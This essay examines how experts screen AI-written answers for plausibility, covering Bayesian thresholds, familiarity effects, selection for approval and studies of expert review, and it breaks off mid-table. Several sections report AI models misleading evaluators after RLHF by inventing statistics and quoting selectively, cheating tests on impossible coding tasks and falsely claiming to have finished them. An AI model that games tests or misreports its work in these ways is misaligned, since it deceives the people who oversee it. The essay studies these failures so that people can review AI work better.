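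Reporting every verdict, along with the experts' views and reasons, avoids these losses. "Four of six passed it, and both objectors think Belgium mattered most" is far more useful than "passed". But somebody still has to decide what to do with the answer, and needs the time and knowledge to interpret the report. Readers may pick out the verdicts they like. The organiser should therefore always keep the full record, but choose the rule for acting on it before seeing any verdicts.

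### Setting the threshold

The right rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false pass, *R* the cost of a false rejection, and *q* the chance that an answer is sound. Keeping the answer costs (1 − *q*)*F* on average, and discarding it costs *qR*. Keeping it is therefore cheaper when:

*q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *R*)

Suppose a historian wants ideas for her next research project. She wastes an hour on each defective answer that gets onto her shortlist, and she reckons that missing a sound one is as bad as wasting nine hours. An answer is therefore worth shortlisting if the chance that it is sound is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Even among the answers that an expert rejects, 18% are sound, so she would do better to read all 100 answers than to rely on the expert's verdicts.

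The expert can still help her by using the four-point scale. Suppose the ratings come out like this:

| Expert's rating | Sound | Defective | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reasonable | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Just reasonable | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Just unreasonable | 5 | 12 | 29% |
| Clearly unreasonable | 1 | 16 | 6% |

Only the last group falls below 10%. Discarding it spares the historian 16 wasted hours but loses her one sound idea, worth nine hours. Discarding the "just unreasonable" answers too would spare her another 12 hours but lose ideas worth 45 hours.

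Suppose a museum wants to print one of these accounts on a wall as the explanation of why Britain went to war. Printing a defective account would mislead thousands of visitors, while rejecting a sound one would only mean that the curator has to write something else. The museum decides that the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second, so its threshold for printing an account is a 95% chance that the account is sound.

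Even a "clearly reasonable" from one expert is not enough for that. The museum could set a stricter standard, but that can make the choice depend more on who is judging. NeurIPS repeated its two-committee experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that if the conference had accepted only the papers selected for its more prestigious presentations, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with 3 in common.

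The museum could instead require three experts to pass the account. An account that all three passed would be 98% likely to be sound if their errors were independent, but only 88% likely if their errors were partly shared. The decision then depends on how correlated the experts' errors are, which the museum can hardly measure.

The museum may find it easier to claim less, by presenting the account as one that some historians hold, next to a rival account that also passed. Printing a defective account would then do less harm, because visitors would know that historians disagree. If the museum considered that mistake only four times as bad as rejecting a sound account, the threshold would fall to 80%, and a single expert's pass would be just enough.

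## Why wrong AI answers can pass

The museum's calculation assumes the historian passes 30% of defective answers, which is probably too low for a capable model's own mistakes. One reason is that readers take ease and familiarity as signs of truth. Another is that developers train models on human approval, which can make wrong answers more convincing.

### Easy reading and familiar claims

In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave college students lists of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each statement was true. Twenty of the statements appeared on every list, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. The ratings of both true and false repeated statements rose, while those of the other statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this rise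 with repetition the illusory truth effect.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe false statements even when they knew the facts. For example, people who could say that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is a kilt were more inclined to believe it is called a sari when that claim was repeated.

The usual explanation is that we read a familiar statement more easily and mistake the ease for truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz produced a similar effect without repetition in 1999 by printing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the statements true more often when the colours were easy to read. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that rhyme has a similar effect. People thought "woes unite foes" described human behaviour more accurately than "woes unite enemies".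 The effect shrank when the researchers told people to separate the wording from the claim, so a similar instruction might help a panel a little.

Most of these effects are small, and most of the participants knew little about the subject. Experts do better, but they also miss errors. Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in history and biology questions with false assumptions, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students had been told to look out for errors. They missed fewer in their own subject than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the researchers put the wrong words in bold and underlined them.

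Another experiment is more encouraging. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant facts about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. These facts made bad explanations more satisfying to lay people and to students taking a neuroscience course. They didn't have this effect on neuroscience experts, who liked good explanations less with the irrelevant facts. A historian may similarly notice that a reference to the treaty of 1839 is irrelevant, but she might be less able to spot irrelevant economics.

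An organiser can't simply tell historians to ignore familiarity, because skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Familiarity is a good cue when a historian recognises an account because the best archival work supports it. But she may also recognise an account from her schooldays, and models tend to repeat accounts that appear often in their training text.

Repetition within the screen could also help wrong answers pass. If one model wrote all 100 answers, 30 of them might make the same false claim about Asquith's ministers, and a historian may find it more convincing the thirtieth time. Nobody appears to have tested this in a plausibility screen. The organiser can check for it by giving each historian the answers in a different random order and seeing whether answers containing the claim pass more often when they come late.

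### Signs of care that no longer show care

Readers also judge an essay by signs of care, such as exact archive references, a fair summary of the opposing view and an admission of what remains uncertain. These signs used to be good evidence because they took work to produce. For example, someone who cites a particular folder in an archive has usually opened it.

Suppose that 80% of sound human essays have these features, but only 20% of defective ones do. Finding them in a human essay then multiplies the odds that it is sound by 4. If a model puts them in 95% of its sound essays and 95% of its defective ones, finding them leaves the odds unchanged. A historian who doesn't adjust for this will still multiply the odds by 4. If 60% of the model's essays are sound, she will think one with these features has an 86% chance of being sound, when the chance is still 60%. Trevor-Roper made the same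 mistake when he took the size of the Hitler archive as evidence that it was genuine.

Some readers already give AI text less benefit of the doubt when its reasoning is hard to follow. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a commenter called "Meme" describes giving a half-written paper to the model Claude and finding some of the reasoning in Claude's text hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and was worth the effort of understanding, but had no such confidence in Claude's. That reaction seems right, though it also means that readers will give up sooner on difficult passages that are sound.

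### Authorship as evidence

According to the article that prompted this comment, Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026 that knowing an expert wrote a text gives us some evidence that its view is worth considering, and more evidence than we would have if an AI system had written the same words.

Schwitzgebel accepts that a good argument is good whoever makes it. But readers have limited time and can't check every nuance outside their narrow specialities, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence. They already use a journal's reputation this way. He thinks experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of having. An AI draft that an expert only approves reflects much less of this sensitivity, because it is easy to accept a word that is nearly right. He thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't object to every use of AI in philosophical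 writing.

The replies challenge different steps of the argument:

- *Other evidence may make authorship unimportant.* Dale Miller agrees that authorship helps him decide whether to read an unknown paper from the internet. But if the journal *Ethics* has published the paper, he thinks it hardly matters any more who wrote it. Another commenter answers that published papers vary greatly, and that the author has usually thought about the subject far longer than any referee.
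- *Some AI results are obviously worth reading.* Matthew Braham asks whether we would ignore an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Kris Rhodes replies that the real question is whether to read a text because an AI system *claims* to have proved it. Mathematicians can also check a proof formally, which rarely works for a philosophical essay.
- *Nobody can enforce the rule.* Eli Alshanetsky agrees that an expert's wording is valuable, but he fears that journals will have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches about style.
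- *The premise may be out of date.* One reader doubts that human experts still think better than AI systems.

The last reply matters most here because Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on how often each kind of author produces good work, which will vary with the subject and the model. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, relays an account from someone working at OpenAI of roughly 1,000 mathematical papers generated with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. This is an anecdote about one person's output, but at that success rate, a reader would be right to want some further sign of quality before starting a paper.

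Hiding from a panel which answers came from an AI system is compatible with Schwitzgebel's argument, although the two seem to conflict. Authorship is evidence about how likely an answer is to be sound before the experts judge it, and Bayes' rule includes this as the prior probability. The organiser can keep the experts' verdicts blind and then combine them with the model's record. If the experts also mark answers down because a machine wrote them, the same evidence gets counted twice.

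### Choosing the answers that judges like

*Optimisation for approval* means training or selecting AI answers by how good they look to human judges. Selection is easier to calculate. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one question, a judge rates them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. We can treat each rating as the answer's quality plus an error unrelated to its quality:

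rating = quality + error

If answer quality and the judge's errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one unit, the ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41 units. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rating is on average about 2.5 units above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to this, so the winner is about 1.25 units better than a typical answer, and the judge overrates it by another 1.25.

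If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, the ratings' standard deviation is √(1 + 4), or 2.24, and the winning rating is about 4 units above average. Quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in ratings, so it contributes 0.8 of those units and error contributes 3.2.

| Answers to choose from | Quality gained, equal spread | Error gained, equal spread | Quality gained, double error | Error gained, double error |
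|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

In this model, selection gives a better answer than picking at random, but the winner looks better than it is. How much this harms the historian's later check depends on whether she makes the same errors as the judge. If her errors are independent of the judge's, she won't overrate the winner on average, but if their errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, she will overrate the winner of the 16 by about 0.6 of a unit on average.

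The bell curve may understate the problem, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose errors again have the same spread as quality, but one answer in 50 also contains an invented statistic that adds 10 units to its rating, whatever its quality. A batch of 16 includes such an answer 28% of the time, and the top-rated answer's quality is on average about 0.9 units above the mean. A batch of 200 includes one 98% of the time, and it nearly always gets the top rating. The top-rated answer's average quality then falls to about 0.7 units above the mean, so choosing from more answers makes the result worse.

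Training a model on judges' approval can have a larger effect than only selecting the answers they approve, because the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to write more of what judges rated highly. A trick that wins approval and appears in one answer in 50 at the start could end up in most answers.

Suppose the developer had already thrown out every answer that a judge exactly like the historian would reject. Of the earlier 100 answers, 66 would be left, and 82% of those would be sound, up from 60%. The historian would pass all 66, so her screen would add nothing. An organiser who applied her old error rates would triple the odds that an answer is sound a second time and wrongly conclude that 93% were sound.

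If an expert passes sound and defective answers at the same rate, *s* and *f* are equal and cancel out of Bayes' rule. The chance that a passed answer is sound is then *p*, the share of all answers that are sound.

If the expert passes half of the sound answers and half of the defective ones, the organiser loses half of the sound answers, and the answers that pass are no more reliable as a group than they were before the check. If she passes defective answers more often than sound ones, her approval is evidence that an answer is defective.

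### Training a model on human feedback

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that ordinary training makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. The training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually collect people's ratings of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

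The researchers trained small language models on two tasks where they knew the correct results. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test.

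| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False pass rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

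After training, the answers were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false pass rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the texts and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

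The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the model invented convincing statistics and quoted selectively from the text. Its faulty programs also became harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but it passed the evaluator's first test and the untrained model's program did not.

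ICLR, a machine learning conference, published this paper in 2025. At the same conference a year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training on the question task, the reward model received none of the text that the question was about. The model in training received only the opening, which they estimate was too little to settle the answer in about 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and because the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it could learn only to sound convincing.

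They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, using complete texts, a newer language model and different prompts. Training now raised accuracy to about 70%, and the misleading behaviour didn't appear. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers. The original researchers replied that they had withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to read a long source, and that cutting long inputs is common in practice.

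Real evaluators did pass many more wrong answers from the trained models, and nothing in the re-examination suggests otherwise. The claim that standard training has this effect is now much less well supported, at least for questions about texts. The evidence from programming is somewhat stronger. Chandna and colleagues found that the training had cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if faults like this explained most of the effect there. They didn't rerun the programming experiment.

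The flaw in the experiment is as useful as the result for someone running a screen, because a judge who reads an argument without its source can reward it only for being convincing. Historians who give quick verdicts on essays without an evidence file are in nearly the same position as that reward model if an organiser uses their verdicts to pick or train a model. The original figures are a fair warning about this set-up, though we can't tell from them how large the effect would be with trained historians and a modern model.

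### Reasons to expect undetected errors in AI research

In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues gave several reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in AI-generated research than in human research. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and where a mistaken conclusion could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. The stakes are much lower in philosophy and history, but some of the reasons apply there too.

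Their first reason, optimisation for approval, has the strongest theoretical support because it follows from the arithmetic above whenever reviewers share the errors of the people whose ratings trained the model. They don't measure how often this happens in research.

They also expect AI systems to make *alien* mistakes, which reviewers don't look for because humans don't make similar ones. In their example, an AI system doing research writes a test of whether a model is secretly scheming, and saves it in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to that model. This reason is less convincing for history, where a strange mistake may be easier to spot than a normal one. A historian may notice a reference to an institution that didn't exist yet, for example. The reason applies better to faults that human authors commit so rarely that nobody checks for them, such as inventing an ordinary-sounding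 quotation.

Volume is a simpler problem. If a model writes 1,000 answers instead of 100 and the historian's error rates stay the same, she passes 120 defective answers instead of 12. She will probably also read faster and miss more.

Outputs from one model, or from models trained on similar data, may also share errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that support the same conclusion but all depend on one unproven assumption. A reader who treats them as ten independent findings will be far too confident. Similarly, ten AI essays that interpret Asquith's letters in the same way may provide little more evidence than one.

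Finally, much more advanced AI systems may someday use arguments that people can't follow. This is speculative, and it has little bearing on an essay about the Cabinet's motives, because historians can understand such an essay even if they misjudge it.

The paper cites a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, and the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. It also cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can present failure as success, but not that reviewers are deceived, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their conclusion that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research is therefore an argument about what may happen, and they present it that way.

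### Experts who read AI work

Three studies come closer to testing experts on AI writing, but they asked the experts different questions.

The oldest study tested whether experts could tell a philosopher's answers from a language model's. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of the five 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They would have got the same score by recognising his answer to about 39 of every 100 questions and guessing the rest. People without a background in philosophy did little better than chance.

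The researchers had expected the experts to score 80%, and *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, also describes the experts' ability to tell the texts apart as less robust than anticipated. Experts would probably not find the task easier with current models. But the researchers didn't ask the experts whether the answers were good. An expert who mistook the model's answer for Dennett's may have missed a serious flaw, or the answer may have been a reasonable one that Dennett could have given. The study shows that AI text could pass as an expert's work in 2023, but not whether defective text could.

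Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared how promising research ideas looked with how well they worked. The ideas were about language models. Experts had written some and an AI system had written the others, and other experts had already rated them all. The study randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper about it. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

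| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas beforehand, but their scores then fell significantly more. They finished slightly below the human ideas, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Scores before and after were mostly weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to produce less exciting papers.

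The comments help explain the fall. Experts who read only the idea often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers who had the results could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Six AI ideas had also impressed people because they included ambitious studies with native speakers, which the researchers then replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

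Selection may also have contributed. The AI system generated thousands of candidate ideas on each topic, and an automatic ranking determined which ones the experts saw. Ideas chosen for how good they look should disappoint on average when somebody tries them. Si and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

An expert who called one of these ideas promising wasn't necessarily wrong, because it can be reasonable to try something that then fails. But the study still suggests a risk in screening answers by how promising they seem. If a historian passes an account because it *would* explain the Cabinet's behaviour, she may be assuming that the letters support it. Someone has to check the letters, and the equivalent step in this study, testing the ideas, took about a hundred hours per idea.

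In the most recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's finished research was sound, and the work failed. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two then-unpublished research papers. For each one, the model had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the model's two papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

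The model had done the engineering competently, but its conclusions went beyond its evidence. In one paper it tried a few ways of using a system's internal signals to detect unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that no such signals would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". A reader who knew less about the question might have accepted the negative result as a modest, honest finding. Defective AI work is not always fluent, though. The other reviewer found the prose so dense and hedged that he often couldn't tell what the model had done.

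These reviewers had worked on the same questions for months, which gave them a great advantage over most panels. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They reviewed only two papers, both bad, so we can't tell whether they would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and have released the reviews so that others can judge. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

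They chose this method partly because they distrust blind peer review as a test of AI research. A reviewer with a few hours to spare may not establish whether a finding is correct. A developer can also generate papers easily, submit many of them and announce only the acceptances. Developers can do the same with plausibility checks. If a historian has a 30% chance of passing each defective answer, independently of the others, and a developer sends her five different ones to the same question, there is an 83% chance that at least one will pass. Anyone who hears that an expert found an AI answer plausible should therefore ask how many answers the expert saw.

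## When experts reject a sound answer

People sometimes discover a false pass when they rely on the answer, but they usually don't discover a false rejection, because nobody relies on an answer that the organiser has discarded. In the earlier example, about 18% of the answers the historian rejected were sound, but she would never have found out which ones.

Experts may reject a sound answer because they hold a false belief about the subject, because they judge people in another society by the habits of their own, or because the answer is unlike anything they have seen.

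### A false belief in the background

A physicist in 1880 would probably have called the idea that light crosses empty space without a medium absurd. Bowkis and colleagues are a little unfair in treating belief in that medium, the aether, as unsupported. Sound travels through air and ripples travel across water, so once experiments had shown that light behaves like a wave, it was natural to conclude that light needed a medium too. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of light, wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1870s that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets.

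Historians made a similar mistake about Thomas Jefferson. In 1873 Madison Hemings, who had been born into slavery at Jefferson's house, Monticello, said that Jefferson had fathered him and all the other children of his mother, Sally Hemings. Jefferson's white grandchildren blamed his nephews, the Carr brothers, and most biographers believed them. Dumas Malone, who wrote a six-volume life of Jefferson, called the story "virtually unthinkable" in a man of his moral standards. Yet Jefferson's records show that he was at Monticello around the time each of Sally Hemings's known children was conceived. In 1997 the legal scholar Annette Gordon-Reed showed that historians had held the Hemings family's testimony to a much stricter standard than the Jefferson family's.

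A year later, geneticists compared Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son. The chromosome of a man descended from Sally Hemings's youngest son matched the Jefferson line, not the Carr line. The test couldn't distinguish Jefferson from his male relatives, and a few historians still favour his brother, but most now accept Madison Hemings's account. Joseph Ellis, a biographer who had doubted it, publicly changed his mind.

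Malone knew more about Jefferson than almost anyone, and his verdict was the kind that a plausibility screen collects. It depended on a belief he could state, that Jefferson wouldn't have done such a thing. When an expert can state the belief behind a rejection, the organiser can at least ask how anyone knows it is true.

### The wrong society's sense of what is natural

Bohannan, the anthropologist in Baron's example, went to live among the Tiv of West Africa convinced that human nature is much the same everywhere. In *Shakespeare in the Bush* (*Natural History*, 1966), she describes telling a group of elders the story of *Hamlet*, which she thought had only one possible interpretation.

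The elders objected almost at once. They said a dead chief can't walk, so the ghost must be an omen sent by a witch. They thought Hamlet's uncle did well to marry the widow within a month, because a younger brother should do so, and two years of mourning would leave her with nobody to hoe her farms. They believed that only witchcraft, or the sight of certain beings in the forest, can make a person mad, and that among the Tiv only male relatives on the father's side can bewitch someone, so the uncle must have bewitched Hamlet. They also believed that only witches can make people drown, so Ophelia's brother Laertes must have killed her.

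These men were experts who reasoned carefully from detailed knowledge of kinship and witchcraft. One of them correctly worked out that Laertes would fight Hamlet, though for a reason that Shakespeare never gave. They also shared Bohannan's starting assumption that people are the same everywhere, and an elder told her that there are therefore always witches.

The elders accepted the story after correcting it until it made sense to them, and they praised the storyteller for making very few mistakes. A historian checking an AI answer can also unconsciously rewrite the account and then approve her own version. Asking her to summarise the answer in a sentence or two would reveal some of these cases.

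Modern readers are just as likely to reject a true motive. In 413 BC the Athenian general Nicias delayed his army's retreat from Syracuse because of a lunar eclipse, and the delay helped destroy the army. A reader who didn't know Thucydides' account might well dismiss this explanation as too silly for an experienced general. If an expert says nobody would have acted in a certain way, the organiser should ask her which people of that time and place she has in mind and what she has read by them.

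### Answers that match no pattern

If skilled intuition is recognition, experts have little basis for judging a new answer and might treat its unfamiliarity as a fault. Researchers have tested this on scientific work, with results that seem at first to conflict.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran part of a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short research proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

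The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 3.9), after allowing for factors such as topic, length and the author's record. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty, and among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score. This analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had the author's details only for proposals from inside the university. They couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average.

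The same experiment gives firmer evidence that specialists are harsh. Evaluators scored proposals closest to their own field about one point lower than those furthest from it. Proposals were assigned at random, so the difference in closeness must have caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. An organiser who recruits only the closest specialists should therefore expect more rejections, some for faults that hardly matter.

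Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found no such penalty at scientific journals. They studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each reference list were. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, compared with an average acceptance rate of 32%. Reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty overall, but editors favoured novel work, both when choosing what to send for review and when choosing between papers that reviewers liked equally.

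Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional did better still, with a gap of 19.9 points between the top and bottom fifths. A paper can be both novel and conventional on these measures if it makes a few unusual connections within a familiar body of work.

The two studies are compatible, since readers of a proposal have to imagine the results, while readers of a finished paper can see them. Teplitskiy himself says in the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage earlier on. A bare thesis about the 1914 Cabinet is more like a proposal, and an essay with the relevant letters attached is more like a paper, so experts who see only the thesis are more likely to reject it for being strange. However, neither study included historians or philosophers, and neither had an independent measure of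 which work was sound.

### Parfit's implausible conclusion

An answer can have a good argument behind it and still seem unbelievable. For example, Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone in the future will inherit our memories, intentions and character in the right way, whether or not that person is us.

Many people find this implausible. We use identity to decide who owes a debt or deserves a punishment, and whether I will be alive tomorrow seems to me to matter as much as anything could. But Parfit's argument is hard to dismiss. In outline, it runs:

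1. If surgeons moved half of my brain into a new body and destroyed the rest, and that half preserved my memories and character, I would survive.
2. Now suppose they put each half into a different body, and two people wake up who both remember my life. I can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and nothing makes me one of them rather than the other. So I am neither.
3. My relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other half had been lost, and in that case I would have had everything that matters in survival.
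4. So I could have everything that matters in survival without continuing to exist.

If the steps are valid, nobody can consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion. But logic alone doesn't determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying he was surer that the pencil in his hand existed than he was of any premise in their arguments. A critic of Parfit can likewise say the conclusion is so incredible that a premise must be false.

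This reply commits the critic to doubting the premises, because in a valid argument the doubt about the conclusion can't be greater than the doubts about the premises added together. If I am 95% sure of each of three premises, I must be at least 85% sure of the conclusion. If I give the conclusion only a 10% chance, my doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 90 points, or 30 each on average. (These are probabilities of truth, which a plausibility judgement doesn't give.) A critic who rejects the conclusion but claims to find all three premises nearly certain is therefore inconsistent, and needs to say where the doubt lies.

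Some philosophers have said where they disagree with Parfit. David Lewis rejected the second step. In his view, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, so each of them survives. Mark Johnston objected to what Parfit builds on the argument. He thinks that even if it is reasonable to treat division as being as good as survival, this is a bizarre exception and doesn't show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. Kathleen Wilkes distrusted the whole method of arguing from imagined cases, because such stories leave out too much of how the world would have to differ for them to happen.

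Parfit's defenders can reply that our intuition about identity isn't good evidence here. In ordinary life, the person who inherits my memories and character is always me, so nobody has had a chance to learn whether identity matters or only that inheritance does. This reply seems right, but it also weakens the argument's premises, since nobody has experience with half-brain transplants either.

The dispute remains open, and Parfit admitted that he found his own view hard to believe. But the case is fairly easy for a plausibility screen, because a philosopher who thinks Parfit is wrong can still see that adopting his view wouldn't be unreasonable, given the argument. She might not see this if the organiser showed her only the conclusion.

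### Reflective equilibrium and its critics

The standard account of how to settle such conflicts is *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgements about particular cases that we made calmly and with no personal stake, and look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we are less willing to keep, continuing until they all agree. Norman Daniels and others add that we should consider rival theories and what we know about psychology and society.

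On this account, an implausible conclusion counts against its premises but doesn't refute them. Carlsmith describes intuitions as having substantial but finite weight, alongside other considerations such as how simple the principles are. He also notes that philosophers may reconcile these considerations in different ways.

Critics doubt that agreement between principles and judgements is worth much if the starting points are bad. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that many of our moral judgements probably come from discarded religious systems, or from customs that once helped a group to survive, and that a moral theory shouldn't have to match them. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many gamblers would, on reflection, accept the principle that a long run of black makes red more likely. Their principle and their judgements agree, but both are wrong. Thomas Kelly and Sarah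 McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to kill people at random occasionally. This person could make all of his beliefs coherent and still be unreasonable.

T. M. Scanlon replies that there is no real alternative. Anyone who rejects a moral judgement relies on another that seems more secure, as Singer does when he appeals to broad principles. I find this convincing as a defence of the method, but it doesn't make the results reliable.

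An expert's first verdict is one of the judgements that go into this process. It should carry some weight, but further thought has to be able to overturn it. A screen that discards answers on the first verdict ends the process before that can happen.

### What humans would endorse on reflection

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy instead of "correct" philosophy because there may be no correct way to do some of it. Philosophers often have to extend a concept to cases it wasn't made for, as when Carlsmith asks whether our existing moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. Different ways of developing those practices may lead to different answers, and perhaps none is objectively right. We may still care that the practices are developed our way, even though we can't say exactly what that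 is. Carlsmith accepts that different people may reflect differently, so someone also has to decide whose reflection counts.

If this is the standard, an expert's first verdict is a forecast of what people would think later. Her values also help determine the right answer, so her recoil from a conclusion bears on whether it is right, even though it may also lead her into error.

A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes, could object that the standard itself may be wrong. Suppose everyone approved of the experiments on pigs, even after all the reflection one could ask for. By Carlsmith's standard, an AI system that defended those experiments would be doing philosophy well. The realist thinks everyone might be mistaken, much as physicists might still believe in the aether if nobody could have done the experiments that ruled it out. Carlsmith allows that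 human-like philosophy may also be correct in this stronger sense, but he doesn't assume it.

For a moral realist, an expert's first verdict is evidence only if human intuitions tend to track the moral facts. A rejection should count for less when something unrelated to those facts explains it well, such as the convenience of eating pigs. In practice, realists also have to rely on human reflection, so they would screen answers in much the same way. They would differ from Carlsmith over an answer that everyone still rejects after long thought. That answer is defective by his standard, but a realist has a reason to keep a record of it.

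### What to do with a rejected answer

Nikolić (2026), in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, argues that journals hold their own decisions to a lower standard than the research they judge. He thinks a decision should have a recorded basis, come from a process whose reliability someone can measure, and be open to challenge. Rejections by a single editor before peer review usually meet none of these requirements. His argument is conceptual, and he hasn't tested whether his reforms would improve decisions, but a plausibility screen can meet all three requirements fairly easily.

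The organiser should first ask the expert to point to the defect, and then act on what she says:

| The expert's explanation | What the organiser does |
|---|---|
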